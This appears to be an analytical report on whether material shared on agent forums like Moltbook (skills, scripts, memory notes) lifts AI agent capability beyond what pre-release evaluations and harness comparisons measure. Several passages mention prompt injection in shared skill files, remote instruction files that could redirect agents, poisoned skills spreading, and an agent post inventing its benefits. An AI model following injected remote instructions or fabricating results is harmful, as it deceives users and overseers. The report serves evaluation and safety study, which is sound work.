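# How much shared scripts, skills and memory notes from agent forums add to AI capability beyond what evaluations measure

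## Agent forums, shared skills and what a capability evaluation measures

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, read and write files, and take many steps before it returns a result. During 2026, agents and their users have published a great deal of material for other agents to use, including scripts, instruction files, note-keeping methods and fixes for common failures. This material doesn't change the underlying model, but it may change what the model gets done. Developers and outside testers measure a model's abilities mainly before release, so if the public material helps, their scores will understate what the same model can do a few months later. The size of that gap has to be measured, and it depends heavily on which setups are compared.

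### From a post to another agent's tool

In late January 2026, an agent on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, described how it had gained control of its user's Android phone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the post in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The user had installed a skill (a packaged set of instructions) for Android control and connected a Pixel 6 over Tailscale, which joins a person's devices into a private network. From a remote server, the agent could then wake the phone, open apps, tap, swipe, type, and read the accessibility tree, a structured description of what is on the screen. It had tried this on Google Maps and TikTok. The post ended with a link to a guide to running the Android Debug Bridge, the standard tool for controlling an Android phone from a computer, over Tailscale. Willison thought the guide was really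 useful.

A second agent that reads this post gains nothing from it until the agent or its user opens the guide, installs the software and attaches a phone. Willison does not report any agent doing this.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a better-documented chain in *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, based on a month of daily observation of Moltbook and several smaller agent forums. One agent found that a shared skill file was open to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent will read, and published a detailed advisory. Within 24 hours another agent had built and shared a verification tool, and others criticised and improved the approach. This is about as clear a case of reuse as the early literature on Moltbook offers. However, the researchers ran agents on the forum themselves, and one person coded the material. The case also doesn't show whether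 the second agent would have written such a tool anyway, or how many agents ever ran it.

### What surrounds the model

In both stories the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, stayed the same. The things that changed were outside them.

A harness is the program that runs the model in its loop. It gives the model tools and controls what enters the model's context, the text available to it at a given step. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are harnesses. So is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It runs on the user's machine, takes requests through messaging apps and works with models from several companies. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw. "Scaffold" is a broader term for everything outside the weights that shapes the model's work: the harness and its prompts, tools, skills and memory.

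A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. *How Agent Skills Evolve*, a study of skills on GitHub, stresses that skills sit outside the model's parameters, so that an agent can acquire a capability without retraining (*How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) also counts tool-usage patterns and domain expertise among their contents). For a stricter definition one can turn to Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, who write a skill as a tuple:

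S = (C, π, T, R)

C is the applicability condition, which takes the agent's observations and goal and returns yes or no. π is the policy, the instructions or code that map observations and the history so far to the next action or a call to another skill. T is the termination condition. R is the interface through which an agent or another program calls the skill, and consists of the skill's name, parameters and return values. For the Android skill, C holds when the user wants something done on the phone, π contains the commands for waking and tapping, and T holds once the screen shows the wanted result.

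The definition is useful mostly because it excludes tools, plans and prompt templates. A tool, such as a web search, is a single operation with no decisions inside it. A plan serves only one task. A prompt template is text with no condition for when to use it or when to stop. Real SKILL.md files are looser than the tuple suggests, and usually have a plain sentence of description in place of C.

That sentence matters because of how agents load skills. Agent Skills, the site for the format's open standard, describes three stages. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each available skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md into its context. It then follows the instructions, running bundled scripts or opening further files as needed. According to Anthropic, the names and descriptions go into the system prompt, the standing text the model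 receives before any request, and the model opens the full file only if it judges the skill relevant.

This arrangement saves context because an agent can have many skills installed while loading only a line or two of each. But the agent may never read an excellent skill if its description is vague. Many software teams use a cruder device, a single AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the root of a project, which the harness loads in full on every message, according to *@skills* (2026). The agent always sees that file, but the whole text takes up context in every task.

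Memory means notes or files that an agent keeps from one session and reads in later ones. Agents need it because their context is limited, and when it fills up, the harness compresses the earlier part and loses details. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes one of the most popular early posts on Moltbook, in which an agent complained in Chinese about this problem. The agent had forgotten its first Moltbook account and registered a second. It listed its ways of coping and asked whether others had better ones. Chen and colleagues observed that many agents had settled on much the same layout of plain files: a curated long-term file, daily logs, notes on particular tools, and a set of skill files. Shared software defaults may explain part of that similarity.

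Some memory techniques are short enough to fit in a post. *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (2026) reproduces one that the poster introduced as "boring but useful". Before its context is compressed, the agent writes three lines giving the goal, the current state and the next step. An agent can adopt this without installing anything.

### Where the material circulates

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It has topic communities, votes and comment threads, and agents join by installing a skill. The user sends the agent a link to a file on the Moltbook site, and commands in that file save the skill to the agent's disk. The file Willison saw also contained an instruction to add an entry to the agent's list of periodic tasks. The agent was to fetch another file, heartbeat.md, from the site and follow it, at least four hours apart each time. *Form Without Function*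 (2026) gives the interval as 30 minutes.

That study has the best evidence that text from the site changes what agents do. It uses 41 archived snapshots of Moltbook's instruction files, from 30 January to 5 March 2026, to compare the forum before and after each change. Posts fell by 48% when Moltbook redesigned heartbeat.md around 1 March. The window after that change was only four days long, and other things may have changed during it, but the drop is large. However, every agent fetches heartbeat.md and follows it as a checklist, which agents don't do with each other's posts.

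Moltbook now belongs to Meta, which announced on 10 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy the forum. The team was to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). AP (2026) quoted Meta as expecting "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses." The site stayed active after the excitement of its first weeks faded. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analysed more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. In November, Atlantico's *Quand les réseaux sociaux n’ont même plus besoin de nous* (2026) still described thousands of agents publishing and debating there.

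It is uncertain how many forum posts agents actually write. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz told Fortune (2026) in February that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. Moltbook has since added a puzzle meant to keep people out, but a person can have a model solve it. A working script helps the next agent whoever wrote it, so estimating capability doesn't always require knowing the author. Authorship does matter when the evidence is an account's report that it tried a technique and did better.

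Finished skills mostly circulate outside the forums. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, call the forum the "discourse layer" of a system whose goods are exchanged in marketplaces. The marketplace closest to Moltbook is ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills, which held a few thousand skills by February. ClawHub attaches security reviews to its listings. It flagged one Moltbook skill for "suspicious patterns" and warned that if an agent stores a key and regularly fetches and follows remote documents, whoever controls those documents could change the agent's behaviour.

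A broader registry, skills.sh, indexes public GitHub repositories. It ranks skills by number of installs and lets a user add one with a single command. *@skills* calls it the dominant registry. The categories overlap in a typical skills.sh entry, *Moltbook Skill*, which has written instructions, a script for reading and posting, and a log of past replies for the agent to keep in its memory files.

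Developers copy skills from the registries into their own code repositories, where the copies begin to diverge from the originals. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that 53% of adopted skills receive no updates afterwards. Other copies change a good deal, as developers add local knowledge or adapt instructions written for Claude to work with Codex. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) examines such changes in forked repositories, which are copies that developers maintain separately. The version an agent runs may therefore be older than the public one, or better suited to its job.

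From here on, "the community library" means all the skills, scripts and advice publicly available to agents on a given date, across all these places.

### What an evaluation holds fixed

Before a model is released, its developer and sometimes an outside organisation test it on a set of tasks. For dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, they want to learn whether the model is close to a level that would call for stronger safeguards. Each task has an automatic check, and the pass rate is the share of runs that pass it. Testers also try to get the model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training, which is called elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would have reached.

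To get a number at all, the testers have to fix five things:

- the exact version of the model
- the harness
- the tools, for instance a command line but no open internet
- the budget of time, tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and attempts
- the date

The resulting pass rate measures the model together with its harness, tools and budget, though people tend to quote it as a fact about the model alone. After release, the model version may stay the same for months while users switch harnesses, add tools and spend more per task, and the library of shared skills keeps growing. Testers often disconnect the agent from the internet so that it cannot look up answers or do damage outside the test. This also keeps it from using anything on Moltbook, ClawHub and GitHub that the testers have not copied in beforehand.

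### Community uplift and the choice of baseline

The quantity of interest is the change in pass rate when an agent gains access to the library while everything else stays put:

community uplift = P(model, harness, library) − P(model, harness, no library)

P is the pass rate on a fixed set of tasks, with the same budget on both sides of the comparison. Uplift is measured in percentage points (pp). The library needs a date because the same model's uplift can differ between March and November. Uplift can be negative, since a bad instruction file may mislead an agent. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which skills chosen by people raised pass rates by 16.2 pp on average, while skills agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 pp.

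Both sides of the formula include a harness, and the choice of harness can determine the answer. Suppose three groups run the same model on the same tasks, with and without the same library.

| Setup | Without library | With library | Community uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model in a minimal loop | 30% | 50% | 20 pp |
| Evaluator's own harness | 48% | 55% | 7 pp |
| Best private scaffold | 60% | 61% | 1 pp |

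The uplift is smaller further down the table because the better setups already include much of what is in the library. If the evaluator's harness writes a checkpoint before each compression of the context, the three-line note from Moltbook adds nothing. A company that has spent months on a private scaffold may have rediscovered nearly everything shared publicly.

All three figures are correct, each for a different question. A hobbyist who connects a model to a simple loop does gain 20 points, but adding that gain to the evaluator's 48% gives 68%, which none of the three groups reaches. For readers of an evaluation report, the relevant baseline is the harness behind the reported score. The score leaves out only the gain from what the evaluator's setup did not already contain, which is 7 points in the example.

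Users need not keep to the evaluator's harness, of course. Write H_e for the evaluator's harness and H_d for the one in deployment. The total by which the report understates deployed performance then splits into two parts:

P(model, H_d, library) − P(model, H_e, no library) = [P(model, H_d, library) − P(model, H_d, no library)] + [P(model, H_d, no library) − P(model, H_e, no library)]

The first bracket is community uplift, measured in the deployed harness. The second is the effect of a better harness alone. For a user with the best private scaffold, the report is 13 points too low, with 1 point coming from the library and 12 from the scaffold. Attributing all 13 points to agent forums would be a mistake, but an easy one, because the library and the scaffold appear together in deployment. The division is also partly a matter of convention, since a published harness could be counted in either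 bracket.

### When a post raises what agents can do

A post raises deployed capability only if four things hold. The technique works, another agent finds it, that agent uses it, and the agent could not have managed without it. For one technique and one kind of task, a rough formula puts them together:

gain ≈ f × u × (q − p)

The gain in pass rate from a shared technique is f × u × (q − p), where f is the chance that an agent comes across the technique, u is the chance that it uses the technique once found, q is its pass rate with the technique, and p is its pass rate without it. With f = 0.4, u = 0.5, q = 0.9 and p = 0.3, the gain is 12 percentage points. If p is 0.85, as for a model that nearly always solves the task unaided, the same post adds 1 point. The formula assumes that agents find the technique equally often on easy and hard tasks. In practice, agents may search mainly when they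 are stuck, and the true gain would then be larger because p is low on those tasks.

Popularity is poor evidence that a technique works. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* recounts a post in which an agent thanked another for a new workflow and described how much it had benefited. The blog's author first took this as a good example of the forum having real effects. Then he noticed that the agent claimed it "used to spend weeks" debating software architecture, although OpenClaw agents had existed for only a few weeks. The agent had made the story up. Chen and colleagues report that the builder of the memory system claimed a 95% saving in tokens, and that claim also needs to be tested by running the system.

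Much of the available data on whether other agents find a technique covers discussion of it. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) tracks how mentions of capabilities travel between Moltbook communities, but not whether agents acquire a capability from reading a post. Attention on the forum is very uneven. A post about a skill that turns a doctor's email newsletter into a podcast drew more than 76,000 comments in the first phase of the site. A later post describing a working self-improvement loop, in which the agent wakes every 15 minutes, does the next item in a plan and logs the run, drew 26. In *Self-improving AI skills*, Dries Buytaert imagines a skill that would find other skill files, compare their approaches and pull in the parts that fit. He calls this a small step from current practice but a terrible idea, because one poisoned skill would spread to everything that trusts it.

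An agent that finds a useful forum post will not necessarily use it. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) documents that in OpenClaw, forum posts enter only the temporary part of the context and the harness does not save them to memory. At each heartbeat, the agent therefore reads the forum with no memory of earlier posts. The paper concludes that the preconditions for learning from other agents' posts are missing, regardless of how the conversation looks.

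Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, offer a little evidence on the other side. They coded 138 comments from five threads and classed 12% as "application", including replies such as "Saving this to my local learnings". An agent that saved the tip to a file would still have it the next week. But the comment doesn't show that the agent saved it, and the paper distinguishes talk that resembles learning from an actual change in behaviour.

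The objection about temporary context is much weaker for skills, because once an agent or its user installs one, the folder stays on the disk and its description loads at every startup. The evidence is very thin, but if forum material does raise capability, it more plausibly does so through posts that lead to an installation.

How much a shared post adds also depends on what the agent could have done alone. Most agents on Moltbook in its first days ran on the same few models, and *Best Of Moltbook* asks why one of them would know tricks that another does not. It suggests that agents discover things while working on their own projects. A post about an undocumented quirk in a company's software is likely to add more than most, since reasoning alone can't reveal the quirk and each agent would otherwise have to stumble on it separately. A three-line note template probably adds less, because a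 capable model could invent it on request. The time limit matters too. If a model would need an hour to work out a fix, a post that supplies it helps a lot in a test with a 30-minute limit and very little in a test that allows a day.

The Android post is a mixed case. A strong model could probably have assembled the setup from the public documentation for the Debug Bridge and Tailscale. The agent had lacked a phone until its user supplied one. An evaluator who gave the model a connected phone would have counted most of this ability before anyone posted about it.

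## How much better scaffolds have raised the scores of an unchanged model

Agent forums date only from January 2026, but research on elicitation goes back further and is the best record of how much capability evaluators have missed by testing a model in a poor setup. Published gains range from zero to 95 percentage points. Most of that range comes from the choice of baseline, and some of the largest gains involved changing the model's weights as well as its scaffold.

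### Gains counted in training compute

The early record is mostly a record of separate papers, each with its own technique and benchmark. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, brought many of them together under the name of post-training enhancements, which covers anything that improves a model after its initial training. They sort them into five kinds:

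- tools, such as a calculator or a web browser
- prompting, such as showing the model solved examples or asking it to reason step by step
- scaffolding, meaning programs that structure the model's reasoning or pass work between copies of it
- solution choice, where the model produces many answers and some procedure picks one
- data, meaning further training on better examples

To compare gains across benchmarks, they convert each one into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have had to increase a plain model's training compute to get the same improvement. Their calculation for Toolformer, a language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools, goes like this:

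1. Take the training compute C of the model without the enhancement. Toolformer builds on GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, which took 1.5 × 10²² floating-point operations to train.
2. Measure performance with the enhancement. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.
3. Estimate C′, the compute a plain model would need for the same performance. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations and still scored lower, so C′ should be larger than that.
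4. Divide. C′/C is more than 3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²², or about 20.

The figure is a lower bound because no plain model in the comparison matched Toolformer. The figure also depends on GPT-3 being a fair stand-in for a scaled-up GPT-J. The two come from different families, and if GPT-3 used its compute inefficiently, a well-trained plain model might match Toolformer with less compute. The gain also varies by task. On question answering, against a different model, OPT-66B, the same method gives a figure of more than 7. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though it had a translator available.

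Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey improved scores as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. The extra training they needed typically used under 1% of the compute of the original run. But the survey's results come from the papers that introduced each technique, not from new experiments, and those papers may have used benchmarks on which the technique does unusually well. Giving the model a few solved examples was equivalent to more than 26x the training compute on one set of language tests and about 2x on two others. A very high ratio can also mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark. One estimate for mathematics, from a curve fitted to a few points, was 1.2 million x, which Davidson and colleagues consider implausible.

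Compute-equivalent gains don't convert into percentage points in any regular way, and a large one can correspond to a modest rise in score. For AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, several training and selection techniques together were worth about as much as a sixfold increase in compute. They raised the 1-billion-parameter model's solve rate by 5.5 percentage points, from 6.7% to 12.2%.

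Some of these models were also changed. Toolformer's extra training used only about 0.1% of the original compute, but it altered the weights, which a forum post can't do. Prompting and scaffolding are closer to what agents share. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave a gain of about 9x on some mathematics tests, though Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer models. An agent scaffold called LATS let GPT-3.5 beat a plainly prompted GPT-4 at programming, a gain of more than 10x, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem. A comparison with equal computation on both sides would show only part of that gain.

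The survey also covers Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent whose skill library is a precursor of today's shared skills. Voyager writes code for particular actions, saves it to the library and reuses it in more complex actions. It learned skills over long periods better than earlier agents did. Davidson and colleagues give no compute-equivalent gain for such cases, because a language model on its own can't play Minecraft at all.

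### METR's experiments with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published experiments to roughly estimate how large a safety margin evaluators should leave for later improvements. The test set had 195 moderately easy tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, web research and estimation problems.

METR first ran the raw pretrained version of GPT-4 in a simple loop with two tools, Bash and Python, and it succeeded on 5% of the tasks. METR then used the same loop to run the versions that OpenAI had trained further for release. The June 2023 version succeeded on 30%, a gain that METR gives as 26 percentage points.

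Next, METR kept that version of the model fixed and worked on the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools, then added tools for file editing, browsing and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the agent propose eight actions at every step and used a reward model to choose among them. The reward model was another copy of GPT-4, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

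Only the 8-point gain was measured on an unchanged model. The 26-point gain came from new weights, so it shows what a developer can add with further training and is weak evidence about scripts or memory notes. The 8-point gain is also very uncertain, because each score has an error of about 6 points either way. The true gain could be zero or well over ten points. METR gave several reasons its figures might be too low, including that it tried a rather idiosyncratic set of techniques and could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface. But it also spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, which probably inflates the 26-point gain.

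In the same experiments, METR also ran two well-known open-source agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct (a plain loop of reasoning and action), on the same GPT-4. Both did noticeably worse than METR's own simple loop. METR had to adapt them to its infrastructure, which may explain some of the loss. Still, an evaluator who used a popular public scaffold in early 2024 instead of a simple loop would have lowered the score.

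### Naptime

The most dramatic increase came in June 2024, on the buffer overflow tests in Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2. In these tests, a model must find an input that overruns a program's memory and makes the program print a score it could not normally reach. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1, and Meta's researchers had concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

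Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. The test gave the model a whole source file and required a single answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Their framework, Naptime, gave the model up to 16 steps, a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter, a debugger, and a way to submit a solution for automatic checking. The scores for GPT-4 Turbo were as follows.

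| Test and setup | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, original prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The first row is Google's rerun of the original test. For the memory corruption rows, Glazunov and Brand had removed an unintended easy solution from the benchmark, and both setups had a tool that detects crashes more reliably.

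On buffer overflows, repeated guessing accounts for little of the improvement. The model scored 0.20 with twenty attempts on the original prompt, but 0.71 with a single attempt when it had tools and room to reason. On memory corruption, Naptime added only 6 points at one attempt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with it than without it. Naptime helped more when the agent could try many times, because scores with the original prompt stopped rising at 0.32 however often the model guessed.

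Weaker models gained much less. With Naptime, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on buffer overflows in twenty attempts, against 0.19 without it. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, Flash's score rose to 0.72. A sentence that short would fit in a forum post, but this one only stated the task, which the original prompt had left out.

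*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses Naptime to argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell that elicitation is complete. The logic is right, and no amount of testing gets around it. But Naptime is a poor guide to how much capability evaluations are likely to miss today. Its baseline had no loop and no tools, so it was weaker than even the bare model in a minimal loop from the earlier example. Evaluators who already run models as agents capture most of the Naptime gain in their scores.

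Glazunov and Brand were cautious about the high scores because each test contained a known kind of bug that the agent could reach from the command line, whereas much of real security research consists of finding the right place to look. By October 2024, Big Sleep, a successor to Naptime, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024). Newer models may have contributed as much to this discovery as the scaffold did.

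### The same model in different harnesses

After evaluators adopted agent loops, the relevant comparison was between one decent harness and another. Many people suspected that METR's general scaffolds lagged behind commercial products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this in February. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate them. For the new test, it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

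Neither product was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything it did worse. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result. The test did not include GPT-5-Codex, the model variant made for Codex, and METR described its own adaptations of both products as rough. METR also noticed that GPT-5 ended many runs in Codex by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

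Other comparisons give far larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several, including one from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with hidden tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in the SWE-agent scaffold and 34% in HAL's generalist one. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. The generalist scaffold makes a model take every action by writing Python, according to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, while SWE-agent specialises in software repositories. The 34-point gaps therefore mostly reflect how poorly the generalist scaffold suits this kind of work, and an evaluator who had used SWE-agent from the start would already have measured the higher scores.

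The gaps are usually smaller between harnesses that both suit the work. *Position* (2026) cites practitioners' reports of gaps of 4 to 10 points for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses, and only one model's score changed much, dropping by 5.8 to 7.5 points in a harness called Pi. Token use varied more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. Under a tight token limit, a saving of that size could raise the pass rate.

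Which harness is better depends on the model. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long software upgrades, compares OpenHands with Terminus 2. Most models score higher with OpenHands, which labels each tool's arguments clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 7.9 points higher with it. Terminus 2 takes several commands packed into one structured reply, a format that GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus handle better. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of four harnesses and several models on six benchmarks, and also found that the ranking of harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark.

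Zhang and colleagues also separate two things that a pass rate combines: whether the agent solved the task, and whether its run ended normally with a result the grader could use. Some score gaps between harnesses may come from differences in how runs end. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses gave agents a different version of the Node software from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with the mismatched version, and the grader crashed. Fixing such a mismatch raises the score without making the agent more capable.

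Small tests can also mislead. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a change of scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on simulated retail service by up to 0.267. The test had only 15 tasks, so this was a difference of four tasks, and the noise from a single trial was about two tasks.

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard covers 89 tasks that an agent performs in a computer terminal, and many of its entries pair the same model with different harnesses. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that entries for the same model have widely different scores, with most spreads well beyond the standard errors. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analyses 143 runs with a statistical model that includes a separate effect for each language model, each scaffold and each pairing of the two. Language models accounted for 88% of the variation in ability,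 scaffolds for 8% and pairings for 4%.

These two findings are compatible. Bulut's percentages are shares of variance, and the leaderboard includes both weak and strong models, so the models' share is bound to be large. The scaffold variance is 0.22 on the log-odds scale, a standard deviation of 0.47. If an agent passes a task half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise its pass rate to about 61%, while a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 82%. The scaffold's effect across the whole benchmark is smaller because agents are nearly certain to pass or fail many of the tasks with either scaffold.

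Bulut predicted the score of a run left out of the analysis by averaging the same model's other runs, and this missed by 4.9 points. Taking the scaffold into account as well reduced the error to 4.1 points. In the same analysis of SWE-bench Verified, scaffolds seem to account for 38% of the variation, but 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the data can hardly separate the effects of models and scaffolds. Among the runs where models and scaffolds do cross, the scaffold share falls to 14%. These results are all observational, because teams choose which model to pair with which scaffold.

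Using the HAL data, Gundlach and colleagues find that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance at a given price than models do. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but holding cost constant removes some of an expensive model's advantage, and their scaffolds include the ill-fitting generalist one. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about one-hundredth of the cost. That saving matters a great deal to someone with a small budget, but much less for the most a model can do with unlimited money.

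### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

Some researchers think scaffolds are becoming less important. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on long agentic tasks, so a model may already have habits, such as planning and checking its work, that an elaborate scaffold once had to enforce. Barnett and Thiergart considered this possible in 2024, though very uncertain. Others think models have a lot of unused ability. Companies move on to the next model before anyone has learned to use the last one well, and they have put far more effort into coding agents than into agents that run a shop or work through a graphical browser.

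METR's result for Claude Code and Codex supports the first view for coding and similar tasks. So does *RoadmapBench*, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3% in one harness and 32.2% in the other, while weaker models' scores changed by 3 to 10 points. This is fairly good evidence because the low scores left plenty of room for a better harness to help, but it covers only one strong model in two harnesses.

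Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the idea more directly. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Before collecting data, Starace registered the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Five models attempted 139 questions in three scaffolds: ReAct, a team of planner, actor and rater, and a planner followed by an executor. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs affected by a software defect.

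| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

As Anthropic's models get stronger, the gap shrinks on the easier Level 1 questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest of the three models, has the largest gap in the study. The Level 1 pattern may partly reflect a ceiling, since the best setups already answered about 84% of those questions correctly.

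The 28-point gap for Opus falls to 14 if the defective runs count as failures. The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds shared the same tools. Their estimated advantages over ReAct for Opus were nearly equal, at 1.20 and 1.29 log-odds, as one would expect if the tools mattered more than the planning. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so a planning scaffold may have supplied some of what the model would normally do for itself. The experiment shows that a strong model can still score much lower in a plausible standard setup, but it is weaker evidence that clever orchestration adds much to a strong model with good tools.

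On CORE-Bench Hard, one of the benchmarks in the HAL data, Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, clearly outperformed everything else. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may train its models inside this harness and adjust the two together, though they say their data can't establish this. If so, it would be hard to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, and an outside evaluator using a generic loop would underestimate the capability customers get. The researchers expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now, but their data cover too short a period to show a trend.

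The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the institute's view that scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing the frontier. This view concerns the best achievable performance, and it is consistent with METR's finding that one competent scaffold is about as good as another.

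The claim about messy real work is the hardest to check. Nearly all the tasks in the harness comparisons above have clear instructions and automatic graders, so they provide little evidence about it. METR acknowledges that its tasks probably differ from those in real use, and that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking in on the work. A null result on autonomous tasks can't rule out a large benefit in an office where the agent has to find out what its user wants, but it isn't evidence of one either. In METR's GPT-4 experiments, most of the improvement came from further training, which someone with access only to the finished model could not have done. That weakens the common argument that the history since GPT-3 is a reason to expect untapped capability.

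*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) separates elicitation, which makes behaviours a model can already produce more frequent, from creation, which adds behaviours it could not practically produce within a finite budget, for instance by giving it tools or new information. The paper is about training, but the distinction also applies to what agents share. A planning template or a reminder to run the tests prompts a strong model to do something it can already do, so such advice should become less valuable as models improve. Facts that no model can deduce, such as the undocumented software quirks mentioned earlier, should keep their value. Claude Code and Codex mainly supply prompts, tools and a way of working. Their failure to beat METR's general scaffolds is a reason to expect little from the workflow advice in the community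 library, but it is almost no evidence about the value of the library's facts.

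## What agents post and how far it spreads

Facts that a model can't work out for itself are the part of the community library most likely to stay useful as models improve. The main studies of Moltbook sort posts by topic, measure how concrete they are, and follow mentions of tools from one community to another, but they don't count these facts. The studies describe reasonably well what an agent could read on the forum, but they provide much less evidence of what it could do afterwards.

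### How much of the forum is usable technique

A post helps another agent only if that agent can act on it. Usually this takes a command, a script or a link to one, along with some account of the system it ran on and what went wrong. Most studies start by sorting posts by topic, which is a cruder measure. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) grouped 106,136 English posts from Moltbook's first week into themes, based on the posts' titles. It put 22% under building code infrastructure, which includes memory, scheduling and workarounds for platform limits. The largest theme, at 31%, was consciousness and identity. Other studies defined their categories differently and got different shares.

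| Study | What it counts as technical | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* | Posts labelled "technology" | 11.8% |
| Chen and colleagues on informal learners | Posts with how-to words such as "built", "how" or "tutorial" | 14.8%, later 18.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Posts about code infrastructure, judged by title | 22.0% |
| *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* | Science and technology, among posts with some substance | 28.0% |

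All of these definitions include many posts that teach nothing. *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* prints twelve posts as typical of its technical themes, and only three give advice that another agent could apply directly: the three-line checkpoint described earlier, a tip on grouping crash logs by root cause, and a checklist for auditing skills. The others are mostly questions, greetings and announcements, and one only reports that an agent on a Raspberry Pi is running its first heartbeat.

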